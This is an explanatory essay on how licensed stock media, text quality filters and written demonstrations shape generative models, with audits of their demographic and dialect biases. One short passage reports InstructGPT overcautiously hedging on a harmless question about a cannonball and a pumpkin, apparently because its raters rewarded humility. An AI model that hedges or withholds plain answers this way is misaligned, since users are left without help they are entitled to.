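Getty Images, one of the largest stock agencies, released an image generator in September 2023 that it built with the chip company Nvidia. Getty trained it on its creative library, which holds pictures made for advertising and design, and left out its news photographs. Like Adobe, Getty offered customers legal protection and promised to pay contributors. It had banned AI-generated submissions a year earlier; such submissions were how Midjourney's pictures got into Firefly's training data. Leaving out news photographs made it harder to generate fake pictures of politicians, but it also excluded many of Getty's unstaged scenes.

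Researchers trained video models on stock footage before most licensing deals existed. In 2021, Max Bain and colleagues at the University of Oxford released WebVid, whose larger version had about 10.7 million short, captioned clips. They collected the clips from Shutterstock's website, where previews carry the agency's watermark. WebVid became a standard training set for video generators, partly because contributors had already written a description of each clip.

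Watermarks in generated video are unusually direct evidence that stock footage can affect a model's output. In 2023, a popular text-to-video model from ModelScope, an Alibaba platform, often produced clips with a blurry but recognizable Shutterstock logo. Users had not asked for the logo, and its only plausible source was the training data. A model that learns to reproduce a watermark could also learn slow camera movements and uniform lighting, but these are much harder to trace to stock footage because they occur in other footage too.

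The Oxford researchers withdrew WebVid in 2024 after Shutterstock objected. By then, Shutterstock was selling training material that others had taken for free. In July 2023 it signed a six-year agreement to supply OpenAI with images, videos, music and their descriptions for training. Licensing gives the AI company Shutterstock's permission, but the model still learns from footage that contributors shot and described for advertisers.

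### Whether Firefly's pictures reflect its training data

Developers can change a model's output at several points after choosing the data, as Adobe does with Firefly. In the slides for *Harm and Bias Evaluation and Solution for Adobe Firefly*, Li (2024), an Adobe engineering manager, lists buying data to close gaps, adding variety when the model responds to a prompt, and using different methods to reduce bias in different regions. The people in Firefly's pictures therefore do not reliably reflect the people in Adobe Stock.

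These adjustments can be easy to see in the images. For *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others*, a small test by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, a reporter gave the same four prompts to Firefly, Midjourney and Kandinsky, a Russian generator. Midjourney's presidential candidates were all white American men. Firefly seemed to rewrite prompts to vary skin tone and gender, and it adapted the flags to the user's country. Its scenes still looked American, with flag-waving crowds for candidates in Germany, where the public does not vote for the president. No generator managed to show a dark-skinned doctor with a light-skinned child.

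Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*. In 2024 they generated 9,060 pictures with the prompt "Photo of the face of a patient with", followed by one of 29 diseases. Two people rated each picture independently, and a third helped resolve disagreements. The bottom row of the table gives worldwide figures for patients, except for the weight figures, which are for the general population.

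| | White | Normal weight | Male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | 87% | 96% | 49% |
| Midjourney | 78% | 93% | 42% |
| Bing Image Generator | 68% | 88% | 55% |
| Meta Imagine | 28% | 93% | 48% |
| Real-world comparison | 20% | 63% | 52% |

Firefly had the highest share of White patients and of patients with normal weight. This would be expected if it had learned from a library like the one Dinour and Shefchik describe, but the comparison is weak evidence for that explanation. Midjourney and Meta's generator differed by 50 percentage points, though neither company presented its model as stock-trained. Firefly was only 9 points above Midjourney, a gap that differences in how companies correct for bias could easily explain.

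Many of the researchers worked in Germany and the United States, so if Firefly adapts people as well as flags to the user's country, some of its White patients may also reflect where the requests came from. The weight results are uncertain, as Wiegand and colleagues acknowledge, because the raters mostly had only faces to judge from.

The even split between men and women probably has little to do with stock photographs. Firefly showed women with prostate cancer and men with eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Photo libraries are unlikely to contain many such pictures. Wiegand and colleagues suspect that a correction for gender bias caused these errors, which fits Li's description of adding variety at the prompt stage.

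Neither AlgorithmWatch nor Wiegand and colleagues measured the clean, evenly lit look that people associate with stock photography. As with the LAION predictor, showing the cause would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained on a stock library and the other on web images, with the same caption style and fine-tuning. Neither group made this comparison. Adobe's rules clearly favor such pictures, and a model can reasonably be expected to imitate its training data. But fine-tuning and reward models can also produce a polished look, so the cause in Firefly's case remains uncertain.

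### Consent and breadth

Licensing stock images answers the serious complaint that companies scraped people's work without asking or paying. It may also keep out much of the kind of abusive material found in LAION-5B, because moderators check submissions and recognizable people sign releases. Early on, critics wondered whether relying on licensed data lowered image quality. PetaPixel's *Adobe Firefly is Way Behind* (2023) asked whether Adobe's commitment to ethics was to blame for weaker pictures, though it praised the approach.

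A loss of breadth is harder to notice than a loss of quality, because a model can make an excellent picture of a kitchen without having learned much about kitchens with peeling paint and branded cereal boxes. Web scrapes contain more of these scenes, along with news events, family snapshots and badly lit rooms. But the audit by Hong and colleagues showed that web scrapes also have strong biases, so replacing stock with web images would not produce a neutral picture of the world.

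Stock agencies have tried to make their collections more diverse. In 2014, Getty created an online catalog of women at work to counter pictures of mothers as frazzled caregivers, according to earlier research cited in *Fairness in Image Search* (2023). Adobe says in *Building with everyone is just building better* that it consults models about how they want to be identified. In a brief for contributors, Shutterstock asks for pictures of women in leadership, people with disabilities and people of different ages, and reports that customers want more Asian, Indian and Hispanic people in business pictures.

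These efforts can change the people in the pictures faster than the style. Shutterstock's brief also reminds photographers, on the same page, to leave space for customers' text. It justifies part of its request by citing customer demand, and a group that few advertisers want to reach has less to gain from that argument.

However, a developer doesn't have to depend on advertisers' demand. It can pay people directly for training material, as was done with the newly filmed footage for Firefly Video Model 2. It could license scenes of cluttered kitchens and tired parents the same way, even if no advertiser would buy them.

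## Text filters that define good writing

Language model developers choose most of their training text with quality filters that learn from examples of good writing. For GPT-3 in 2020, the examples were encyclopedia articles, books and popular web pages. Many newer filters learn from an AI model's grades of web pages, or from questions with clear answers.

### How the GPT-3 filter worked

GPT-3 was a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe how OpenAI filtered Common Crawl to train it:

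1. The researchers chose positive examples. These were Wikipedia, a collection of books from the web, and WebText, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Unfiltered Common Crawl pages were the negative examples.
2. They trained a simple classifier on the words in both groups and used it to score every page from 0 to 1.
3. They drew a random number for each page and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus its score.

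The random numbers followed a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are large. With the setting the researchers used, the chance of keeping a page is

P(kept) = 1 / (2 − score)⁹.

A page that scores 1 always stays. The chance of staying falls to 42 percent at a score of 0.9, 2.6 percent at 0.5 and 0.2 percent at 0. Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring pages, but also a few that didn't resemble the examples.

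Filtering and near-duplicate removal reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, about 1.3 percent of the original. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, attributes the whole reduction to the classifier. That probably overstates the classifier's effect, because *The Pile* (2021) reports that a similar classifier, used with the same rule and setting, kept 6 percent of pages.

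OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on the reference texts themselves. These texts made up about 18 percent of the available text but 40 percent of the text used in training. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia 3.4 times on average, but used less than half of the filtered web pages.

### Whose writing resembles the examples

The people who wrote these examples don't represent the general public. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) found that 1 percent of the web domains in an open copy of WebText supplied 75 percent of its documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* supplying the most. The Reddit users who picked the links were 71 percent male, according to 2016 figures cited in the paper.

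To test how the filter scores other writers' work, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. They trained it on 240 million words of reference text and an equal amount of raw web text, and it classified new samples of the two correctly 91.7 percent of the time. They then used it to score 910,000 articles that students published between 2010 and 2019 in the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers suit this test because they are all the same kind of publication, and census data can describe the area around each school.

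For 968 of the schools, the researchers estimated how the average score varied with each feature of the school or its area while holding the others constant. Scores here run from 0 to 100:

| Difference between schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely urban instead of entirely rural | +6.9 |
| 10 percentage points more adults with a college degree | +0.6 |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 |
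| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

Most of these effects are small, but they add up. In an invented example, one school is in an entirely urban county where 70 percent of adults have degrees. The other has a quarter as many students and is in an entirely rural county where 20 percent of adults have degrees and homes cost a quarter as much. The estimates imply a gap of about 13 points between the two. Under GPT-3's rule, an article that scores 0.43 is twice as likely to be kept as one that scores 0.30, although both chances are below 2 percent.

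Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that all the features together explain only 14 percent of the variation in schools' average scores. The figures describe neighborhoods and counties, not the students who wrote the articles, and the sample includes only schools that used a particular website template.

The link with wealth is the least certain. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added either students' race or the local Republican vote to the analysis. The difference between urban and rural areas remained significant when they added race, but not when they added the Republican vote. Rural areas vote heavily Republican, so the data can't easily separate location from politics.

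Students' topics affected their scores more than where they lived. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. The comparison of schools did not account for topic, so some of the gap between areas may come from students writing about different things.

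Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter with three other standards of good writing:

- **Accuracy.** They scored about 17,600 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers had rated as reliable or unreliable. The two groups received similar scores.
- **Exam marks.** Scores for 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored almost 70 points higher than essays on whether to travel in a group, which tended to include personal experiences.
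- **Literary prizes.** Among works that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than fiction and nonfiction. They even scored lower than fan fiction.

These standards have their own biases, and the researchers note that 84 percent of Pulitzers had gone to white authors by 2016. OpenAI also didn't design the filter to check facts or judge poems, but the results show that a high score is a poor guide to quality in these other senses. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that any choice of reference texts carries a language ideology, linguists' term for unspoken beliefs about whose language is better or more correct.

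### From encyclopedias to lessons

FineWeb-Edu, which the company Hugging Face released in 2024, uses a different standard, educational value. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) began with 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl that they had already cleaned with fixed rules. They had Meta's model Llama 3 grade 460,000 of the pages on this standard from 0 to 5.

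The developers' instructions define educational value narrowly. A page earns its first point for basic information on an educational topic and its third for introducing "key concepts relevant to school curricula". For full marks, it must be perfectly suited to teaching in primary or grade school and free of "non-educational or complex content". The developers kept the level low so that Llama 3 wouldn't favor highly technical pages such as scientific abstracts. Even an excellent legal ruling or short story could earn few points.

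Penedo and colleagues then trained a linear model to predict the grade from a page's embedding, much as LAION did with ratings of pictures. They kept only pages with a predicted grade of at least 3, discarding 91 percent of the text and leaving 1.3 trillion tokens.

A small language model trained on this selection did better on some tests than one trained on the same amount of ordinary FineWeb text. It scored 37 percent, compared with 33 percent for the other model, on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 57 percent, compared with 46 percent. It also needed only 38 billion tokens to reach an MMLU score that took about 300 billion with the next-best open dataset.

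*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced another influential filter, called DCLM. Its positive examples were instructions with answers and popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations of difficult subjects. DCLM therefore favors pages that read like a helpful reply, a style that developers otherwise teach mainly in fine-tuning.

Developers who use DCLM typically keep the highest-scoring 10 percent of pages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) credits FineWeb-Edu and DCLM with showing that a model can match ordinary results with as little as a tenth of the text.

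### Positive examples in 2025 and 2026

A single filter is limited because good writing differs between genres. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) points out that a high-quality Reddit post does not look like a high-quality academic paper. Some developers now train separate filters for separate subjects. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), the developers trained a mathematics filter on an existing collection of mathematical web pages and a code filter on software package documentation, using 500,000 positive examples for each.

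Filters for other languages often depend on English or on AI models trained mostly on English. *Gaperon* (2025), a project to build English and French models, used Llama 3.1 to rate the quality of documents and trained a classifier on the ratings. For French, the developers combined this with an older score, which measures how well a simple statistical model, usually trained on Wikipedia, predicts a document's wording. They kept documents with a high rating if the older score was high or medium, and documents with a medium rating only if the older score was high. This left 715 billion French tokens.

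The positive examples in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) include a multilingual version of MMLU, another set of exam questions called INCLUDE, collections of instructions, and about 75,000 conversations between people and GPT-4 in 74 languages. The negative examples are random web pages, which the researchers assumed to be mainly "boilerplate, informal prose, or noise", so a chatty but well-written blog post counts as a negative example.

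To avoid collecting examples in each language, Sabolčec and colleagues had Qwen3, a Chinese AI model, translate about 5 million web documents from 100 languages into English. They scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters, then trained a new classifier to predict those scores from embeddings of the original texts.

Scoring English translations is a practical way to filter text in languages with few curated examples, but the scores apply to the translation, not the original. Although the researchers told Qwen3 to preserve the original's style and even its mistakes, wordplay and rhythm are often lost. The standard is also still an American company's definition of a useful page for schools, or a preference for Reddit explanations.

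### When one model's judgment trains the next

Penedo and colleagues tested their classifier on 50,000 grades they had held back. It scored 82 percent on F1, a measure that combines how many educational pages it found with how many of its choices were correct. Here "correct" means that Llama 3 had given the page at least 3 points, so the test can't show whether teachers would agree. In a simplified form,

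grade(x) = educational value of x + grader's bias toward x.

A classifier trained on enough of Llama 3's grades learns Llama 3's biases along with the qualities of good writing. If Llama 3 grades confident, tidy prose too highly, the classifier will too, and a test that uses Llama 3's grades as the correct answers will count this shared error as accuracy.

Each of these filters also builds on earlier AI judgments. According to Penedo and colleagues, Meta had already used a similar filter, trained on AI-generated labels, to choose training data for Llama 3. Llama 3's grades then defined quality for FineWeb-Edu, and Sabolčec and colleagues extended that standard to other languages. For languages beyond the top 100, they compared their classifier's scores with those of three other AI models, which were given a prompt similar to FineWeb-Edu's. The scores agreed at least somewhat in almost every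 case. This agreement shows that the classifier had learned the standard, but it is weak evidence that speakers of those languages would choose the same pages.

The process is not completely circular, because people wrote the grading instructions and most of the web pages, and benchmarks give an independent, if limited, check on the result. A bias can also pass from one model to the next without growing. It would grow if each new model learned from a narrower selection and therefore graded more narrowly than the one before. None of these projects tested for this, which researchers could do by having successive generations of a model grade the same pages and comparing the grades with those of human readers.

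### What the filters remove

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), the largest audit of text filters, links web pages to what their creators say about themselves. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and took one other page from each. They applied six quality filters and four programs that detect English. For each occupation or other role that people named, the researchers calculated the share of pages that scored in the top tenth and the share that scored in the bottom tenth. If a role made no difference, both figures would be 10 percent.

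| Reference texts | Most often in the top tenth | Most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages, as for GPT-3 | Correspondents (38%), game developers (37%) | Home inspectors (33%), realtors (24%) |
| Reddit-linked pages | Game developers (43%), game designers (39%) | Home inspectors (31%), residential specialists (27%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents (32%), mayors (30%) | Quilters (25%), home inspectors (24%) |
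| Wikipedia | Laureates (35%), sopranos (33%) | Wedding planners (21%), home inspectors (20%) |

Every row used the same method, so the differences come from the reference texts. Game developers' pages score well when Reddit users choose the examples, and sopranos' pages score well when the examples are encyclopedia articles. Much of the difference reflects subject matter. Few people would miss most of the pages home inspectors write to attract customers, but the filter based on Wikipedia also put 20 percent of pages by people who called themselves "momma" in the bottom tenth.

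Some results went against the researchers' expectations. They predicted that filters would favor organizations, which can afford editors, but nearly all the filters favored individuals. They also found no significant link between a country's scores and the size of its economy. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations did score higher, though the relationship was weak.

The clearest regional bias came from the programs that detect English. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as those associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed languages, and others were in English but the program misclassified them because they contained local names.

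In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters on web texts in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Thirteen were more likely to remove these texts than texts in the English associated with white Americans. These included filters for language, offensive content and quality. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference.

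They also estimated how many documents in 12 training collections contained African American Language. The share was 0.03 percent in FineWeb and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, about 33 times lower. The exact ratio is doubtful because the software that identified the texts made many mistakes. When three native speakers checked a sample from another collection, they found features of the language in fewer than half of the documents. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which an educational filter would rightly remove.

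The FineWeb developers' own measurements also support this. They compared the perplexity of models trained on the two datasets. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific preprints | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia articles on physical sciences | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Wikipedia articles on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
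| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in English associated with white Americans | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

Educational filtering made the model better at science and worse at entertainment and casual conversation. It doubled the model's perplexity on one group's tweets and more than doubled it on the other group's, where perplexity was already much higher. This comparison doesn't depend on software finding rare texts in a huge collection.

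Keeping more text in a dialect does not necessarily represent its speakers well. Native speakers of African American Language reviewed texts with features of the dialect from the filtered version of C4, an older web collection. They judged that about half were unlikely to come from a native speaker, including some marketing posts by companies. They also considered more than a quarter of the texts inappropriate for a model to imitate, though they often disagreed about which ones.

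### What the benchmarks reward

There is good evidence that these filters produce better models for the same computing cost, but the gains are uneven. Sabolčec and colleagues trained small models in 21 languages on equal amounts of text. The first model's data had passed only fixed rules, while the other two learned from the 10 percent of pages that scored highest under the adapted filters. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

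| Test | What it asks | Fixed rules only | FineWeb-Edu standard | DCLM standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science questions | 38.8 | 49.0 | 45.5 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science questions | 31.8 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Global-MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 27.4 | 29.9 | 28.5 |
| XWinograd | What a pronoun refers to | 60.5 | 61.8 | 63.1 |
| INCLUDE | Regional knowledge | 28.2 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
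| XNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 40.9 | 41.2 | 41.4 |
| HellaSwag | The likeliest end to an everyday scene | 54.3 | 54.7 | 54.5 |

The two science tests show by far the largest gains. A filter that selects pages suitable for teaching schoolchildren helps a model answer school science questions. This is useful to the many users who want a model that knows science, but it doesn't show that the discarded pages were worse in general. On HellaSwag, which draws partly on video captions, choosing the "best" tenth of the web made almost no difference.

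Benchmarks also influence the filters directly. Penedo and colleagues chose a minimum grade of 3 because it gave the best balance between scores on knowledge and reasoning tests and scores on other tests, such as HellaSwag. When developers use MMLU and INCLUDE questions as positive examples, the filter selects text that resembles those tests. A higher score on them is then weaker evidence of general quality, even if no answers have leaked. Deas and colleagues note that common benchmarks rarely contain African American Language, so a developer who filters it out is unlikely to see a lower score.

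Gao's experiments show how more varied tests can reveal a loss from filtering. He applied a filter like GPT-3's to web text at six levels of strictness, trained models on equal amounts of text from each level, and gave them 13 tests. Average accuracy rose and then fell as the filter became stricter, and the strictest setting was almost never the best. The share of text resembling novels held steady until the filter had discarded about 60 percent of the pages, then dropped sharply. Accuracy on a test based on passages from fiction fell at a somewhat stricter setting. Gao attributes this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

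Sabolčec and colleagues tested for cultural bias with questions about everyday life in different countries. A larger model whose final training used their FineWeb-Edu filter got 61.6 percent right, against 61.4 percent with a filter trained on examples in many languages. They conclude that adapting an English filter to other languages does not in itself introduce a cultural bias, provided the English filter is unbiased. But whether it is unbiased is the main point in dispute. The test also compared two filters with each other, not with unfiltered text, so it can't show what filtering removed. Results for single countries are too uncertain to help, since the percentages for Brazil imply that it had only about 25 questions.

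The benefit also depends on how much of the training uses filtered text. The larger model had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, and the researchers varied the filtering only for the last 63 billion. Its average benchmark score was 52.9 percent with no quality classifier, 53.2 percent with the FineWeb-Edu standard and 53.4 percent with DCLM's.

The drawbacks of filtering also depend on the rest of the training data. A developer can use FineWeb-Edu for science and add novels, conversations and speech transcripts from other sources. Penedo and colleagues suggest adding books and transcripts, and acknowledge that academic benchmarks may not reflect how people use language models.

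## Written demonstrations for chat models

After pre-training, a language model continues whatever text it receives. If a user types a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, since both patterns are common on the web. Developers turn the model into a chat assistant partly by fine-tuning it on written demonstrations. These strongly influence how the assistant addresses people, including how long its answers are, how sure it sounds and what it refuses to do.

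### How a demonstration teaches a manner

In this kind of training, the model receives a request x and learns to predict the demonstrated answer y, one token at a time. Each step lowers the loss

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which is smallest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the habits of the people who wrote the answers. If 80 percent of the demonstrations begin by acknowledging the question, a model that fits them well will begin about 80 percent of its answers that way.

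Demonstrations usually cover different subjects but are written in a similar style. A set of a thousand answers on a thousand subjects contains only one example of each subject, but a thousand examples of how long and formal an answer should be and when to use lists. This is why a small set can have a large effect on style.

Demonstrations also teach a model which questions to treat as open. If someone asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, one writer might list arguments on both sides, while another might give a recommendation. The list looks more neutral, but it treats the question as undecided, which some vegetarians and some farmers would object to.

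### InstructGPT's contractors

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the best-documented early case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some they made up themselves. More than 96 percent of the data was in English.

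OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations. The contractors then ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. The training penalized InstructGPT for moving too far from the version trained on demonstrations, so the contractors' writing still influenced the model at this stage.

Candidates for the job took a screening test with four parts:

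- They marked which texts were sensitive, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political. The researchers wanted about 75 percent agreement with their own marks.
- They ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
- They wrote answers to delicate prompts. The researchers graded these from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of about 6.
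- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

The last part was meant to produce a team with broad knowledge, since OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group. The other three parts favored candidates whose judgment resembled the researchers'.

Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary demographic survey. Of these, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and almost 90 percent had a degree. Ouyang and colleagues describe the group as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, which is accurate only if Bangladesh is counted as part of Southeast Asia.

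*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* says that InstructGPT follows the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" rather than human values in general. It adds that customers' prompts also shaped the data, and that OpenAI chose those customers from a waiting list that started with its own employees.

In its instructions for the final evaluation, OpenAI asked contractors to decide borderline cases by considering which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. That standard is sensible for most requests but odd for a poem or a political argument. The instructions also settle some questions of neutrality. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the false premise rather than call the matter unclear.

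Some of InstructGPT's answers were too cautious. Its answer to a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin was that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect they caused such hedging by telling contractors to reward humility about what one knows. If so, the hedging came from the rankings rather than the demonstrations.

The training made the model much more useful. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT models invented facts in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

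Contractors who had not taken the screening test or produced any training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. This suggests that the model had not just learned the quirks of 40 people. However, the new contractors came from the same two companies, and GPT-3 was so bad at following instructions that people with very different tastes could agree that InstructGPT was better.

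### LIMA's 1,000 examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how few demonstrations a model needs by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

| Source | Examples | Average length of answer in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
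| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum | 150 | 274 |
| An existing collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |

Articles from wikiHow made up a fifth of the examples but were so long that they supplied more than half of the answer text before the researchers trimmed the longest items.

Zhou and colleagues wanted varied questions with answers in a uniform style, that of a helpful AI assistant. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, that mentioned other answers, or that used "I" or "my". They changed the usual opening of wikiHow articles from "This article" to "The following answer". Jokes and sarcasm often got the most votes on Reddit, so they picked the Reddit examples by hand. In the answers they wrote themselves, they often acknowledged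 the question before answering it.

These rules have practical reasons, since an assistant doesn't own a roof and shouldn't claim to. But a ban on "I" and "my" also excludes a roofer's account of what went wrong on a job and what she would do differently. In tests by Gururangan and colleagues, GPT-3's text filter similarly gave lower scores to articles that used "I" or "you".

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 percent with Anthropic's Claude, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. These were strong results for a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples, and LIMA also beat a version of the same LLaMa model fine-tuned on 52,000.

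The test was not fully independent. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they acknowledge that the writers of those prompts had been in contact with the writers of the training prompts.

Only 13 of LIMA's demonstrations showed a full or partial refusal. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit. A few examples were enough to teach the general idea of refusing, but not which requests to refuse.

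Zhou and colleagues explain the results with their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which format and style to use with people. Meta's researchers explain the success of Emu's 2,000 photographs in much the same way.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a smaller model, one on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and the other on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT then graded the helpfulness of both models' output from 1 to 6, and the model trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher. The researchers attributed the difference to response quality, but the filtering had applied style rules as well as quality checks. ChatGPT may have rated the answers as more helpful simply because they sounded like an assistant's.

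### Whether fine-tuning teaches only style

Later studies mostly support the hypothesis but suggest that "format and style" is too narrow a description. One study reports direct evidence for the hypothesis in its abstract, which *OpenScholar* (2024) quotes. It introduced URIAL, a method that gets assistant-like answers from a model without fine-tuning by placing a few examples in the prompt. If a few examples can bring out an ability, the model must already have had it.

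In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave language models 96 requests such as "Name a tree." For three open models, developers had published versions from successive stages of training. Fine-tuning on demonstrations moved these models furthest toward the answers most models give, and later stages changed little. Parikh cites Fortier and colleagues, who argue that this step amplifies preferences already present after pre-training. This fits the idea that fine-tuning adds little knowledge. But the choice of "oak" is content rather than phrasing, so demonstrations also affect what a model mentions first.

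In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried to teach models new facts by training them on the contents of Claude's constitution, the company's published statement of how Claude should act. Some models learned from ordinary documents, and others from the same information written as questions and answers. The models trained on documents recalled the facts better and made fewer things up. The researchers suspect that a chat example containing an unfamiliar fact can teach the model that the assistant invents facts when asked.

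### Who writes demonstrations now

As models improved, AI laboratories needed people who knew more than the models did to produce and judge training data. The American companies Surge AI, Mercor and Scale AI recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and writers for this work. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI in 2025.

Job advertisements are a poor guide to the size of this workforce. The journalists Arends and Cleary collected more than 5,770 postings by Mindrift, which belongs to the data company Toloka, but found only 238 different job titles, several of them variations on "Freelance English Editor – AI Tutor". According to the Pulitzer Center's account of the investigation, such companies do not promise work to the people they recruit, and use the size of their workforce to win contracts from technology companies.

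Laboratories now disclose less about these workers than OpenAI did in 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of how developers set their models' values, found no comparable information about annotators for GPT-4 and later work. It also misstates one of the older figures, reporting that 53 percent of InstructGPT's contractors were based in Southeast Asia. That was the share of contractors answering a survey who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian.

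The suppliers often can't fill this gap. Wangari and Vaidyanathan report in *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce* that contracts often limit what suppliers may say about their work.

As with image models, companies are more open about the experts who help test chat models than about those who provide training examples. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers, OpenAI reported working with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. The physicians mainly wrote criteria for grading answers and did not supply demonstrations for a model to imitate.

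Models now write many of the demonstrations. Meta reported in 2024 that most of Llama 3's fine-tuning data came from models. For many prompts, the latest version of Llama produced several answers, and a reward model chose the best. For some experiments in *Teaching Claude Why*, Claude drafted both the user's request and the answer, then revised them. People still wrote the constitution and the instructions for each step.

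Few companies publish how many of their demonstrations people still write, so it is hard to say how much models have replaced experts. A model trained on another model's demonstrations also picks up that model's habits, which may come from contractors whom nobody on the new project has met.

### Where "delve" came from

The word "delve" is the best-known possible trace of such contractors. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found that "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024. ChatGPT also overused "delves", along with 20 other words and word forms such as "intricate" and "underscores".

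In April 2024, Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that chat models picked up "delve" from the workers who had rated and written answers for AI companies. Many of them lived in African countries, and the word is reportedly more common in formal Nigerian English than in Britain or America. When the investor Paul Graham called the word a sign of ChatGPT, Nigerian writers objected. The novelist Elnathan John replied, "Habibi, come to Nigeria," according to Pulse Nigeria.

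Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries. They found no sign that the words were especially common in any one variety of English. But most of the national samples contain only about a million words, which is very little for studying rare words.

They also compared two versions of Llama 2, the pre-trained model and the one trained further for chat. The pre-trained version was about equally uncertain about human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten ones. The chat version was clearly less uncertain about ChatGPT's, with an entropy of 0.89 per word, compared with 1.05 for the human ones. This suggests that the difference came from the training after pre-training, but that training used both demonstrations and people's choices, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

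To test whether people favor such words, Juzek and Ward asked 201 participants in India to choose between pairs of abstracts. The result was inconclusive. Participants tended to reject abstracts that began with "delve", perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT.

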